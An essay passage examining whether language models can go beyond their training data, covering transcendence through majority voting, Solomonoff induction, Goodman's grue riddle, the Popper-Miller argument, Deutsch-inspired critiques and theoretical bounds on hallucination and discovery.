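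*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model trained to predict human text can do better than the people who wrote it, even though a perfect predictor would also reproduce their errors. In its idealised setting, several experts answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. If the model samples its answers from this mixture, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. This limit applies to plain imitation, but a program can also sample at a low temperature, which favours the most probable answer.

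Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. At temperature 1, the model in effect copies a randomly chosen expert on each question, and is right 70% of the time. Near temperature zero, it always gives the majority's answer. The majority is right when all three experts are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

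The model is now right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the experts who taught it. With 101 such experts, it would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this with chess. They trained small language models on written records of online games, without including the rules or any view of the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at about a 1500 rating. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied, which left fewer individual blunders to average out.

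Majority voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it keeps those that people share. In 1500 nearly every European astronomer thought the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and a vote would have upheld that view. Lowering a model's temperature similarly makes it favour the common view over a rare one like Copernicus's. Voting also can't produce an idea that none of the voters has. But it can combine familiar steps into new sequences, so a model that takes the majority's move each time may play a whole game that none of its teachers could have played. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

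In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found two more ways past the ceiling. A model can learn whom to believe on which subject, provided that experts write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts from different experts. One expert may know which town a painter comes from, and another may know who that town's mayor is, though no expert knows both. In an invented world of such facts, a model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write down the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. This is a very simple case of what Boden calls combinational creativity. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, which is closer to what the Popperians have in mind.

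Sutskever had a more ambitious reply to the ceiling argument. He told Patel in 2023 that you could ask a good enough predictor what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, and that there was a good chance it could extrapolate how they would behave even if no such person exists. This would avoid the ceiling, but it assumes that the model generalises well far outside its training distribution, which is much of what the doubters deny.

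### Are language models the wrong kind of compressor?

Solomonoff induction is an idealized mathematical version of the link between compression and understanding. It predicts by combining every program that could have produced the data so far, giving each n-bit program a weight of 2^(−n). A program that is ten bits shorter therefore counts 1,024 times as much, so simple laws that fit the data dominate the prediction. No computer can carry this out exactly, but some researchers have argued that training a language model approximates it.

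Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, they describe the models as lossy compressors, which keep the gist and throw away detail, as JPEG does with photographs. They tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a fixed list of programs, and compared them with a crude code that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. A Solomonoff-style mixture that reserves a tenth of its weight for this code can never fall behind it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the code, and the median was 36.5 bits behind.

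This is good evidence that these models don't approximate the ideal. It is weaker evidence about whether larger ones understand physics or mathematics. The models did worse partly because they gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce, which is reasonable for a system trained on web pages and not told that this is a laboratory exercise.

The paper's argument about self-improvement is more relevant. If a new model learns only to reproduce an old model's output, perfect training gives you the old model again. Improvement requires an outside standard, such as an experiment or a proof checker, that can show that the current model is wrong. Zenil and colleagues doubt that AI will improve itself without what they call symbolic model synthesis, which means building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. This is close to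 Popper's conjecture and criticism. However, they describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and a neural network that actually builds and tests such structures would satisfy them. They think frontier systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are no longer purely statistical models. Their objection is therefore to scaling prediction alone, and it barely applies to a system that also learns from tests.

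### Prediction alone or the whole recipe

Greg Brockman made the most confident statement of the scaling view in 2026. In April he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". His reason was the second step of the argument, that deep learning learns "the underlying rules that generated the data" and can apply them in new contexts. But he was talking about OpenAI's reasoning models, which learn from reinforcement as well as from text, and he expected progress from scaling both.

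By then, Sutskever no longer believed the narrower version. In a December 2024 talk, he said that the era of pretraining, the next-token prediction stage, was ending because the internet's supply of text was running out. The podcast host Dean Ball recounts the talk to his co-host Lee in *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. In Hoffmann's formula, the third term stays constant if D stops growing, however large the network becomes. A year later, Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research.

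The two versions of the claim come apart in data that Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses in reply to Pachocki and compared both companies' losses with an index that combines many tests of ability. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

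| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher, mainly because of large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but still scores below both o1 and o3. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed around the time reasoning models arrived. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities a model already has. A later section discusses whether it also adds new ones.

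These figures count against the claim that better prediction is all that matters, but prediction may still be necessary. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's losses barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply in 2026, and the mathematical breakthroughs followed. He doubts that this timing shows causation, because nearly everything about the models was improving at once. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR also found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in the capability index.

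### What scale can still claim

Another difficulty for the scaling view is Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) observes that "most" allows for the very strongest to have used more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months, a result that took 8 × 10^26 operations two years ago now takes 10^26.

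Some of this progress comes from better training text rather than better programs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. At the small scales tested, better text accounted for most of the improvement.

Scaling alone, in the sense of using more of everything with an unchanged method, did not produce the models of 2026. People also had to find better methods and choose better data. Scale still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas, and some inventions reach their full benefit only in large models. His statement doesn't show that Deutsch was right, either. Deutsch expected progress to wait for a philosophical breakthrough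 about how people create knowledge, but researchers made a lot of progress by improving the efficiency of systems that still start by predicting text.

The forecast increasingly depends on models helping to improve their successors. Pachocki thinks AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and says it has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. Anyone who argues from this that models will have new ideas is assuming that they will have new ideas about machine learning. Those may be relatively easy to start with, because a researcher can test one by training a small model and measuring its loss.

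## Does the argument against induction apply to trained neural networks?

The Popperian critique describes a generative model as a program that generalises from examples, and many people who study these models would agree. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) places large language modelling in "the inductivist paradigm" because training turns a vast number of texts into an equally vast number of rules for continuing a text. If induction cannot produce theories, it seems to follow that language models can't either.

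But Popper thought that induction does not happen at all, not just that it is a poor way of learning. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that there is "neither psychological nor logical induction". Language models plainly learn something from their training, so a Popperian has to say that they learn in some other way. We can't infer from the argument against induction what that other way can achieve.

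### Green and grue

The critique starts from the claim that data never single out a theory. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration in the 1950s, when he invented the word "grue". If we set the cutoff at 1 January 2030, an object is grue if someone observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two theories make different predictions about emeralds dug up in 2031.

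Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't make it more contrived than green, as Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so green would seem contrived to them. Aaronson thinks that people who choose their basic words "against the grain of the world" should expect to make wrong predictions. That is sensible, but it assumes we already know which words fit the world.

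Counting a theory's assumptions does not help either. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that a physicist can define a quantity Ξ so that any theory, however crazy, becomes the single assumption Ξ = 0. He proposes allowing only formulations whose basic quantities scientists can measure directly, with ordinary error bars. Seventy years after Goodman's book, no solution is widely accepted.

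The Greek in Deutsch's example, who thought the Earth's tilt sets the seasons only in the known world, held the same type of theory, with a border in place of a date. Deutsch would reject both theories as bad explanations. Emeralds are green because their crystals contain traces of metals such as chromium, and nothing about chromium makes 2030 special.

Assigning probabilities to theories doesn't remove the difficulty. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (Masrani, 2021) compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white". Suppose we give the first theory a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.01, and think there is a 0.2 chance that all the swans we observe in Austria will be white. If they are, Bayes's rule divides both theories' probabilities by 0.2, which gives 0.5 and 0.05. In a result Popper called "shattering", both theories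 have become more probable, but the first is still exactly ten times as probable as the second.

The argument is less damaging for a learner that starts with sensible preferences, because the evidence preserves those too. A single white swan in Hungary would also refute the violet theory. Martin and colleagues report another example from Popper, in which the evidence available in 1917 fitted Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity equally well. This seems wrong, since Mercury's orbit already counted against Newton's theory.

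### What a network adds to the data

A neural network trained on photographs of emeralds with dates up to 2029 would almost certainly predict green emeralds in 2031, though its data are equally consistent with a prediction of blue. It would predict green because of what machine learning researchers call inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data leads a learner to prefer one of the rules that fit the data over the others.

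Every learner needs such a bias. Suppose a program has to label eight kinds of mushroom as edible or poisonous, and has seen the right labels for six. There are four possible ways to label the last two. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing gets one of the two right on average, which is no better than flipping a coin. Computer scientists proved a general version of this in the 1990s, in the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner is right about half the time on examples it has not seen.

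Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that most of the problems in the average never come up in practice. They measure a data set's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all possible data sets are random noise, which no program can compress much. For example, at most one binary string in 1,024 has a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string. Real data sets compress well because the world has regularities. A learner that prefers simple rules can therefore do well on a wide range of real problems.

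Neural networks appear to have this preference. When Goldblum and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 on number sequences, the models strongly favoured sequences that a short formula could produce, and the bigger versions did so more. Untrained language models, whose parameters were random, also favoured simple sequences, so part of the bias comes from the network's design rather than its training data. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of airline delays after the researchers rearranged the tables as images. The training method adds to the effect. Engineers routinely penalise large parameter values, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that this acts as a very strong preference for functions that a short program can compute.

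This is a good answer to anyone who thinks networks only record their data, but it doesn't show that networks favor the same theories we do. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies Goodman's riddle to images that a network misidentifies after changes too slight for people to notice. The network relies on features that people find incomprehensible but that often do predict what is in a picture. We see green things as similar because that was useful to our ancestors, and since a network has no such ancestors, some of the patterns it extends to new cases may seem as odd to us as grue.

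### Who supplied the hypotheses?

A critic can accept all this and answer that the bias came from the engineers, who limited the hypotheses the network could ever consider when they chose its design. Thomas (2025) makes this argument in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, which builds on Popper and Deutsch. A network's layout, its list of tokens and the length of text it can take in determine a family of functions, each of which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. Training selects one of these functions, and spending more computation on an answer only changes how the program draws samples from it. Thomas compares language models to a pocket calculator, whose possible operations are also fixed. He argues that a model therefore cannot correct some errors, however much data it gets, because it has no way of expressing the idea that would correct them.

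The family of hypotheses is far larger for a neural network than for a calculator. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and if each can take 65,536 values, the number of possible settings has nearly two trillion digits. Many settings compute the same function, so there are fewer distinct hypotheses than settings, but nobody chose the hypotheses one by one.

A more important problem is that Thomas's "hypothesis" is a function from texts to probabilities, whereas a scientist's hypothesis is a claim about the world that people can write down in a text. A fixed set of tokens doesn't limit those claims much, just as 26 letters were enough for Darwin to state his theory. A language model can in principle output any theory that can be put into words, and it can define new terms as it writes and then reason with them.

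Random typing has the same range, and the critic can add that training on human text steers a model towards what people have already said. The answer then depends on whether the search reaches the right part of the space. Thomas's fixed family can't settle that, because it is the same whether the search goes well or badly.

### A learner that considers everything

Solomonoff induction, the ideal that combines all programs and gives shorter ones more weight, looks like a way to avoid depending on the engineers. It leaves out no hypothesis that a computer could express. It also comes with a remarkable guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* in a general form. If a hypothesis starts with weight *w*, then over any sequence of observations, however long,

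total extra loss compared with that hypothesis ≤ −log₂ *w*

So if a program with weight 2^(−100) predicts the world well, the mixture falls at most 100 bits behind it, even after a billion observations. The mixture can therefore predict well in the long run even if it initially gives the right theory almost no weight.

No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce. Suppose someone claims to have such a program, which predicts the next digit in any sequence of 0s and 1s. We can then write a second program that runs the first one at each step and prints whichever digit the first gave the lower probability. A program produced this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the right digit a probability above one half. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem only because it is not itself a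 program. To calculate its predictions exactly, we would need to know what every possible program will eventually print, and some programs run forever without printing anything.

Putnam's argument applies to every language model. If brains are computers, as Deutsch thinks, it applies to people too, so it can't distinguish people from language models.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) presents a theorem that a well-trained language model approximates Solomonoff induction. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version makes explicit an assumption that the prior constructed in the paper is already close to Solomonoff's, which is much of what Wan and Mei needed to show. Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection, that the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any prediction method, one can design a language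 in which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. This is Goodman's riddle again, since the grue theory has the shorter program in a language designed around grue. Sterkenburg concludes that every real learner, including deep networks, has restrictive biases, and that researchers should work out which situations those biases suit.

Even a working Solomonoff machine would not satisfy Deutsch. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Scientists with such an oracle would still have nearly all of their work to do. It could predict that a spaceship we described would explode on take-off, but it could not explain why or how to design a better one.

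An engineer with such an oracle could at least try millions of designs and keep the one that flew. Some defenders of prediction argue that the difference between predicting and explaining disappears if you ask for the right predictions. A spectator who has only watched a conjuring trick can't predict what the audience would see if someone removed three sides of the box, and a person who can predict it probably knows how the trick works. I think they are mostly right about what counts as evidence of understanding. But a program that gives the right answers may still be unreadable, and then nobody can use it to criticise a theory or to think of a better question.

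One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* thinks the two camps mostly talk past each other. In his view, Solomonoff's method finds the truth by eliminating programs that conflict with the observations, and the extra weight on short programs is little more than a technical detail. He sees the method as similar to Popper's, except that it starts with all the guesses, though a Popperian will object that coming up with them was the hard part.

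### Popper and Miller's proof

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller tried to show that evidence cannot give a theory any inductive support. The abstract of their paper in *Nature* says that Popper had been producing proofs that induction is impossible for more than fifty years, and that this one "strikes us both as pretty". (Popper and Miller (1983), *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*.)

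Suppose a ten-sided die has landed out of sight. The hypothesis *h* is that it shows 1 or 2, so P(*h*) = 0.2. The evidence *e* is that it shows 5 or less, so P(*e*) = 0.5. If *h* is true, *e* must be true. Someone peeks and reports that *e* is true. Five faces remain possible and *h* is true on two of them, so the probability of *h* rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

This looks like inductive support. But Popper and Miller split *h* into two weaker claims, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not-*e*", which together are equivalent to *h*. The probabilities change as follows:

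| Claim | Before the report | After the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| *h* or *e* | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not-*e* | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The claim "*h* or *e*" follows from *e* by logic alone, so its gain, they argue, is deductive. The other claim is what one has to add to get *h* back, so they identify it with everything in *h* that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability falls. The change is always

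−(1 − P(*e*)) × (1 − P(*h* | *e*))

which is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 here and can never be positive. They concluded that the result is "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

The arithmetic is right, but few philosophers accept the conclusion. The most common objection is that "*h* or not-*e*" isn't everything in *h* that goes beyond *e*. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* illustrates this by dividing Euclid's axioms into the parallel postulate and the rest. Pythagoras's theorem follows only from both parts together, so a list of what each part implies will omit it. Similarly, *h* itself goes beyond *e*, and its probability doubled. The die also shows why "*h* or not-*e*" becomes less probable. Before the report, it was true on seven faces, and *e* is false on five of them. Learning that *e* is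 true rules out those five, whatever *h* is.

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, disputes the other half of the split, "*h* or *e*". He describes two cases with identical logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In both, "*h* or not-*e*" loses 0.2. In one case, "*h* or *e*" gains 0.3, so the hypothesis gains 0.1 overall. In the other, it gains only 0.1, so the hypothesis loses 0.1. Logic can't explain the difference because it is the same in both cases. The gain in "*h* or *e*" depends on how probable that claim was beforehand, so Eells denies that the gain is purely deductive.

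Giordano (2022), in *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox*, thinks the theorem is close to trivial. If the support for *h* is the sum of two parts, and one part gets more support than *h* as a whole, the other must be negative. In the table, one part gets 0.5 and *h* as a whole gets 0.2, so the other part must be −0.3. Popper and Miller challenged their critics to say what the excess content is if not "*h* or not-*e*", and a few philosophers have proposed alternatives. But the proof depends on Popper and Miller's own definition of excess content, so it was up to them to defend that definition.

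Thomas also relies on the theorem, but the formula he prints for it splits the change differently. For the die, it gives +0.2 and 0, so the countersupport he wants is zero whenever a theory entails its evidence.

Even if Popper and Miller were right, their theorem would have little bearing on language models, which assign probabilities to words, not theories. It would apply equally to people who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

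### Where guesses may come from

Popper's own philosophy allows new ideas to come from any source, including a language model. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he wrote that how someone gets a new idea may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logic of science. Kekulé's dream of a snake was as good a source as any, because what mattered was whether the ring structure he proposed for benzene survived testing. Miller's *Machine Guessing I* argues that all knowledge ultimately depends on blind conjecture, and that any rule for generating conjectures is itself conjectural. A trained network is such a rule, so on this view it needs no prior justification, and we judge it by testing what it produces.

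So Popper's logic doesn't rule out a statistical model that generates theories. If he was right that no theory follows from the data, that is equally true of people's theories.

A follower of Deutsch has two good replies. The first is that guesses are easy to produce, and a source that never criticises its own guesses leaves the most important work, criticism, to somebody else. A later section examines systems that pair a generator with an automatic check. The second is that Deutsch thinks scientists vary existing ideas with the intention of improving them, which is far from blind. But the second reply is about which sources are likely to do well, and Miller's position doesn't require a source to have any such intention.

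### Does the critique rule out people too?

A brain's basic layout comes from its genes. Everything it learns after birth begins with signals from its senses, and it learns by changing the connections between its cells. At this level of description, a brain, like a neural network, is a system with a fixed design that adjusts itself to its input. People create new explanations, so fitting this description can't be enough to rule them out.

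Deutsch would say that this is the wrong level, and that what matters is the program the brain runs, which conjectures and criticises. That's a reasonable answer, but by the same standard we should judge a network by the program it runs after training, not by what the training rewards.

It isn't clear that training is the "instruction from without" that Popper said doesn't exist. A network begins with random parameters. It makes a prediction before it gets the answer, and training changes it to the extent that the prediction was wrong. This is closer to Popper's "searchlight" theory, in which expectations come before observations, than to the "bucket" theory he rejected, in which the mind passively collects observations. But the training algorithm calculates from each example how to adjust every parameter, which looks a lot like instruction. Reinforcement learning fits Popper's account better,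 because the model produces its own attempts and the reward only selects among them.

Evolution is a harder case for the critics because it produced eyes and wings without understanding or foresight. Thomas, following Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto, defines knowledge as information that helps to cause its own persistence, and he accepts that evolution creates it. But he denies that this knowledge is explanatory, since the genes for an eye contain no theory of optics. By analogy, a language model could create useful knowledge without producing any explanations.

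This distinction is sound, but evolution also produced human beings, who do explain things. The process worked without a theory of how explanation works, and it favoured only genes that left more copies of themselves. So a blind process that improves a fixed measure can produce a creature that invents theories and chooses its own aims, and has done so at least once. The critics can answer that this took about four billion years and happened in one lineage, and that nobody has given a reason to expect the same from training on text. That is a reasonable argument that training is unlikely to have this result, but not that it cannot.

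### A research programme built on the critique

Thomas wants to use Deutsch's ideas to design a better system, while most of Deutsch's followers use them to explain what AI cannot do. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as the ability to use that knowledge to solve problems. He says modern AI systems have high competence and low intelligence. He asks three questions about any candidate for general intelligence. How do its possible errors change as it acts and learns? Which errors can it not reach with the hypotheses it has? And how does it come up with new hypotheses that bring those errors within reach?

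Thomas's strongest argument is about causes. A barometer falls before a storm, so a table of readings and storms fits the theory that the falling needle causes the storm. Only an intervention, such as pushing the needle down by hand, shows that this is wrong. Thomas builds on a standard result of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that observations alone do not in general determine what would happen if someone intervened, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. However, a language model's training texts also include many reports of experiments in which people intervened, along with explanations of what happened. Pearl's result therefore applies much better to a model trained on barometer tables than to one trained on the internet.

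Thomas proposes design principles that would make a system's mistakes easier to find. One of them is a consistency check for analogies. An order for three items at $15 each, with 20% off and then $5 for shipping, comes to $41, or 36.90 euros at 0.90 euros to the dollar. Converting the prices to euros first and then doing the sum should give the same result. If a system's two routes give different answers, its mapping between the two domains is wrong, and it can detect this without being given the right answer. The same check works for family trees and company hierarchies, where a parent's parent corresponds to a manager's manager. The sequel, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), models causal mechanisms as constraints that a researcher can edit one at a time, but it does not directly address general intelligence. Thomas calls his principles commitments rather than solutions. Keeping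 an analogy consistent is much easier than thinking of a good one, and his third question, which is the one Deutsch cares about, remains open.

Thomas also explains why language models can seem to create knowledge. A person in conversation with a model chooses the questions, spots the mistakes and supplies facts. People then publish the conversations that went well and forget the others. Thomas calls the result "borrowed intelligence", and says that any insight is in the person's memory and notes, because the model's parameters never changed. Readers of impressive transcripts should keep this selection in mind. The point about parameters is weaker, because a model that works alone for hours and keeps its own notes has a memory outside its parameters, much as a mathematician has a notebook. Whether the intelligence is borrowed depends on how much a person contributed, and one can check that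 case by case.

### Which premises are matters of logic?

On an online forum, a follower of Deutsch wrote that language models "remix what exists in their training corpus" and do not originate explanatory theories. One reader answered that the claim had, as far as they could tell, "zero supporting evidence", and that they would bet heavily against the prediction that language models will never originate such a theory. The reader added that we don't know how people create language or prove theorems either, yet we have built machines that do both. Someone else replied that the claim was true as it stood, because no language model had yet produced an explanatory theory, and asked whether the bet was about one year or a thousand.

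The original post supported its claim by pointing out that Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks and that Einstein did not calculate relativity from examples. These facts concern how people arrive at theories, and they leave open whether a network could make a similar guess. The post also used Popper's argument that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries. If he is right, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident about which systems will never make a discovery.

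The exchange went badly partly because the critique mixes two kinds of premise. It is a matter of logic that an explanation goes beyond the data and that no learner can generalise without some prior preference, as grue and the mushrooms illustrate. These premises apply to people and machines alike, and they imply that every new explanation begins as something like a guess. The claim that only criticism turns guesses into knowledge is a thesis about what knowledge is, and one can accept it without thinking less of neural networks.

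The other premises are empirical. Whether a discoverer must be able to revise its own standards, as Deutsch thinks, depends on how discoveries happen. Whether a trained network only extends the patterns in its examples, and whether this remains true with more parameters, data and computation, depends on the network. Testing these two claims about networks means giving models problems whose answers were not in their training data.

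## Can a model trained on known facts state true ones it has never seen?

A language model that goes beyond its training data will sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which AI researchers call hallucinations and mostly study in order to eliminate. But a model can state a new truth only if it gives some probability to statements missing from its data, which is also why it hallucinates. Statisticians can estimate how much probability a good predictor should give to such statements. It is harder to estimate how much of that probability goes to true ones, and the answer depends heavily on one's assumptions.

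### Estimating what has not turned up yet

The theory starts with a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park while breaking German ciphers. Suppose a collector catches ten butterflies: four of one species, three of another, and one each of three more. To estimate the chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet, Turing's method divides the number of species she has caught exactly once by the size of the catch, which gives 30%.

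She can estimate the chance that her next butterfly will be a new species by taking each of her ten butterflies in turn and asking whether its species would have been new to her if she had caught only the other nine. The answer is yes for the three single specimens and no for the other seven, so her estimate is three in ten. Statisticians call the total probability of everything that has not turned up yet the *missing mass*. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of butterflies caught, so with 10,000 butterflies it is about one percentage point.

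### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as the fact that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is a *monofact*, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training examples.

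Suppose the monofact rate for lunches is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of future reports will describe lunches that are not in the data. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to these unseen lunches. But nothing in the data shows which of them took place. Far more of them didn't happen than did, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false reports, even if every training document is true.

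Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.007, and the one before it is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The result doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule.

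Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films. As they raised the monofact rate from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%, and the models became less well calibrated, which the formula allows for. In a second experiment, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training reduced a small neural network's hallucinations by about 40%, but made it overconfident about its training data. Repetition is a good way to reduce false biographies, but it probably does little to help a model make discoveries.

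Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program could look up answers in a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". They blame tests that reward guessing, and suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one gains one, and "I don't know" scores zero. A hunch with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 on average, so a model trained on such tests would learn to withhold it. That is sensible for questions about birthdays, but in research it would be better to let the model state the hunch and label it as a guess.

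### The assumption that rules out discovery

Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose there are a million unseen statements, and at most a thousand of them are true. Each then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so whichever ones the model picks, on average at most one in a thousand will be right.

Under these assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that a model that "innovates", meaning it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, almost certainly hallucinates. With the numbers above, there is at least a 99% chance that 90% or more of the probability it gives to new statements goes to false ones. Spreading the probability widely doesn't help, because most of the candidates are false, and neither does concentrating it on a single candidate, because the model has no way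 to pick the right one.

These theories also use an unusual definition of a fact. As Das and Srivastava point out, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data has some chance of producing. If a model trained on physics papers from before 1900 wrote down general relativity, and no physicist of the time had any chance of writing it, the output would count as a hallucination under these theories. Kalai and Vempala adopted the definition for convenience and say they could do without it. But they do need to assume that all unseen statements are equally likely, which is clearly wrong for science, though reasonable for facts like what someone ate for lunch.

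The result is different if the facts have even a little structure. Suppose someone has a rule, "multiples of k", and gives 12, 24 and 36 as examples. You can't tell whether k is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, but 48 is a multiple of all of these, so you can safely give it as a new example. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a general version of this, which Das and Srivastava describe. A learner that sees only correct examples can eventually produce new ones that are all correct, even when it can't identify the rule.

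A learner that avoids errors this way makes a narrower range of statements. If the rule was "multiples of 3", such a learner would never mention 15. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the same kind of problem with some errors allowed, and proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there are problems on which a learner can achieve that combination but no better. So a model can state true things it has never seen, sometimes without any errors, if they follow a pattern it can consider.

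### A frontier between the known and the arbitrary

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, divide the possible statements in Kalai and Vempala's theory into three groups. Observed statements are in the training data. Frontier statements are not, but the data make them plausible, and each is true with a probability between two numbers, α and β. The rest are arbitrary statements, almost all of which are false. In chemistry, a new formula in which the electric charges balance might be a frontier statement, while a random string of elements and numbers would be arbitrary.

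A model that writes frontier statements will produce both discoveries and falsehoods, and the ratio between them has limits:

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries / frontier falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the model makes between one discovery for every nine frontier falsehoods and one for every falsehood. This follows almost directly from the definition of the frontier, since statements with a 10% chance of being true are true one time in ten. Where the ratio falls in this range depends on which frontier statements the model produces most often.

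The theory's main results concern how often a model makes discoveries at all. Leaving out some terms that shrink as the training data grow or as arbitrary falsehoods become more numerous, the bounds are:

discovery probability ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error)

discovery probability ≥ α × (1 − leakage) × (monofact rate − calibration error)

Leakage is the share of the model's new statements that are arbitrary. Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, leakage is 0.4, α and β are as before, and calibration is perfect. For the lower bound, 200 of every 1,000 statements are new, and 80 of these are arbitrary. A tenth of the remaining 120 are true, so 12 are discoveries, a probability of 0.012. The upper bound ignores leakage. If all 200 new statements were on the frontier and half were true, there would be 100 discoveries, a probability of 0.10.

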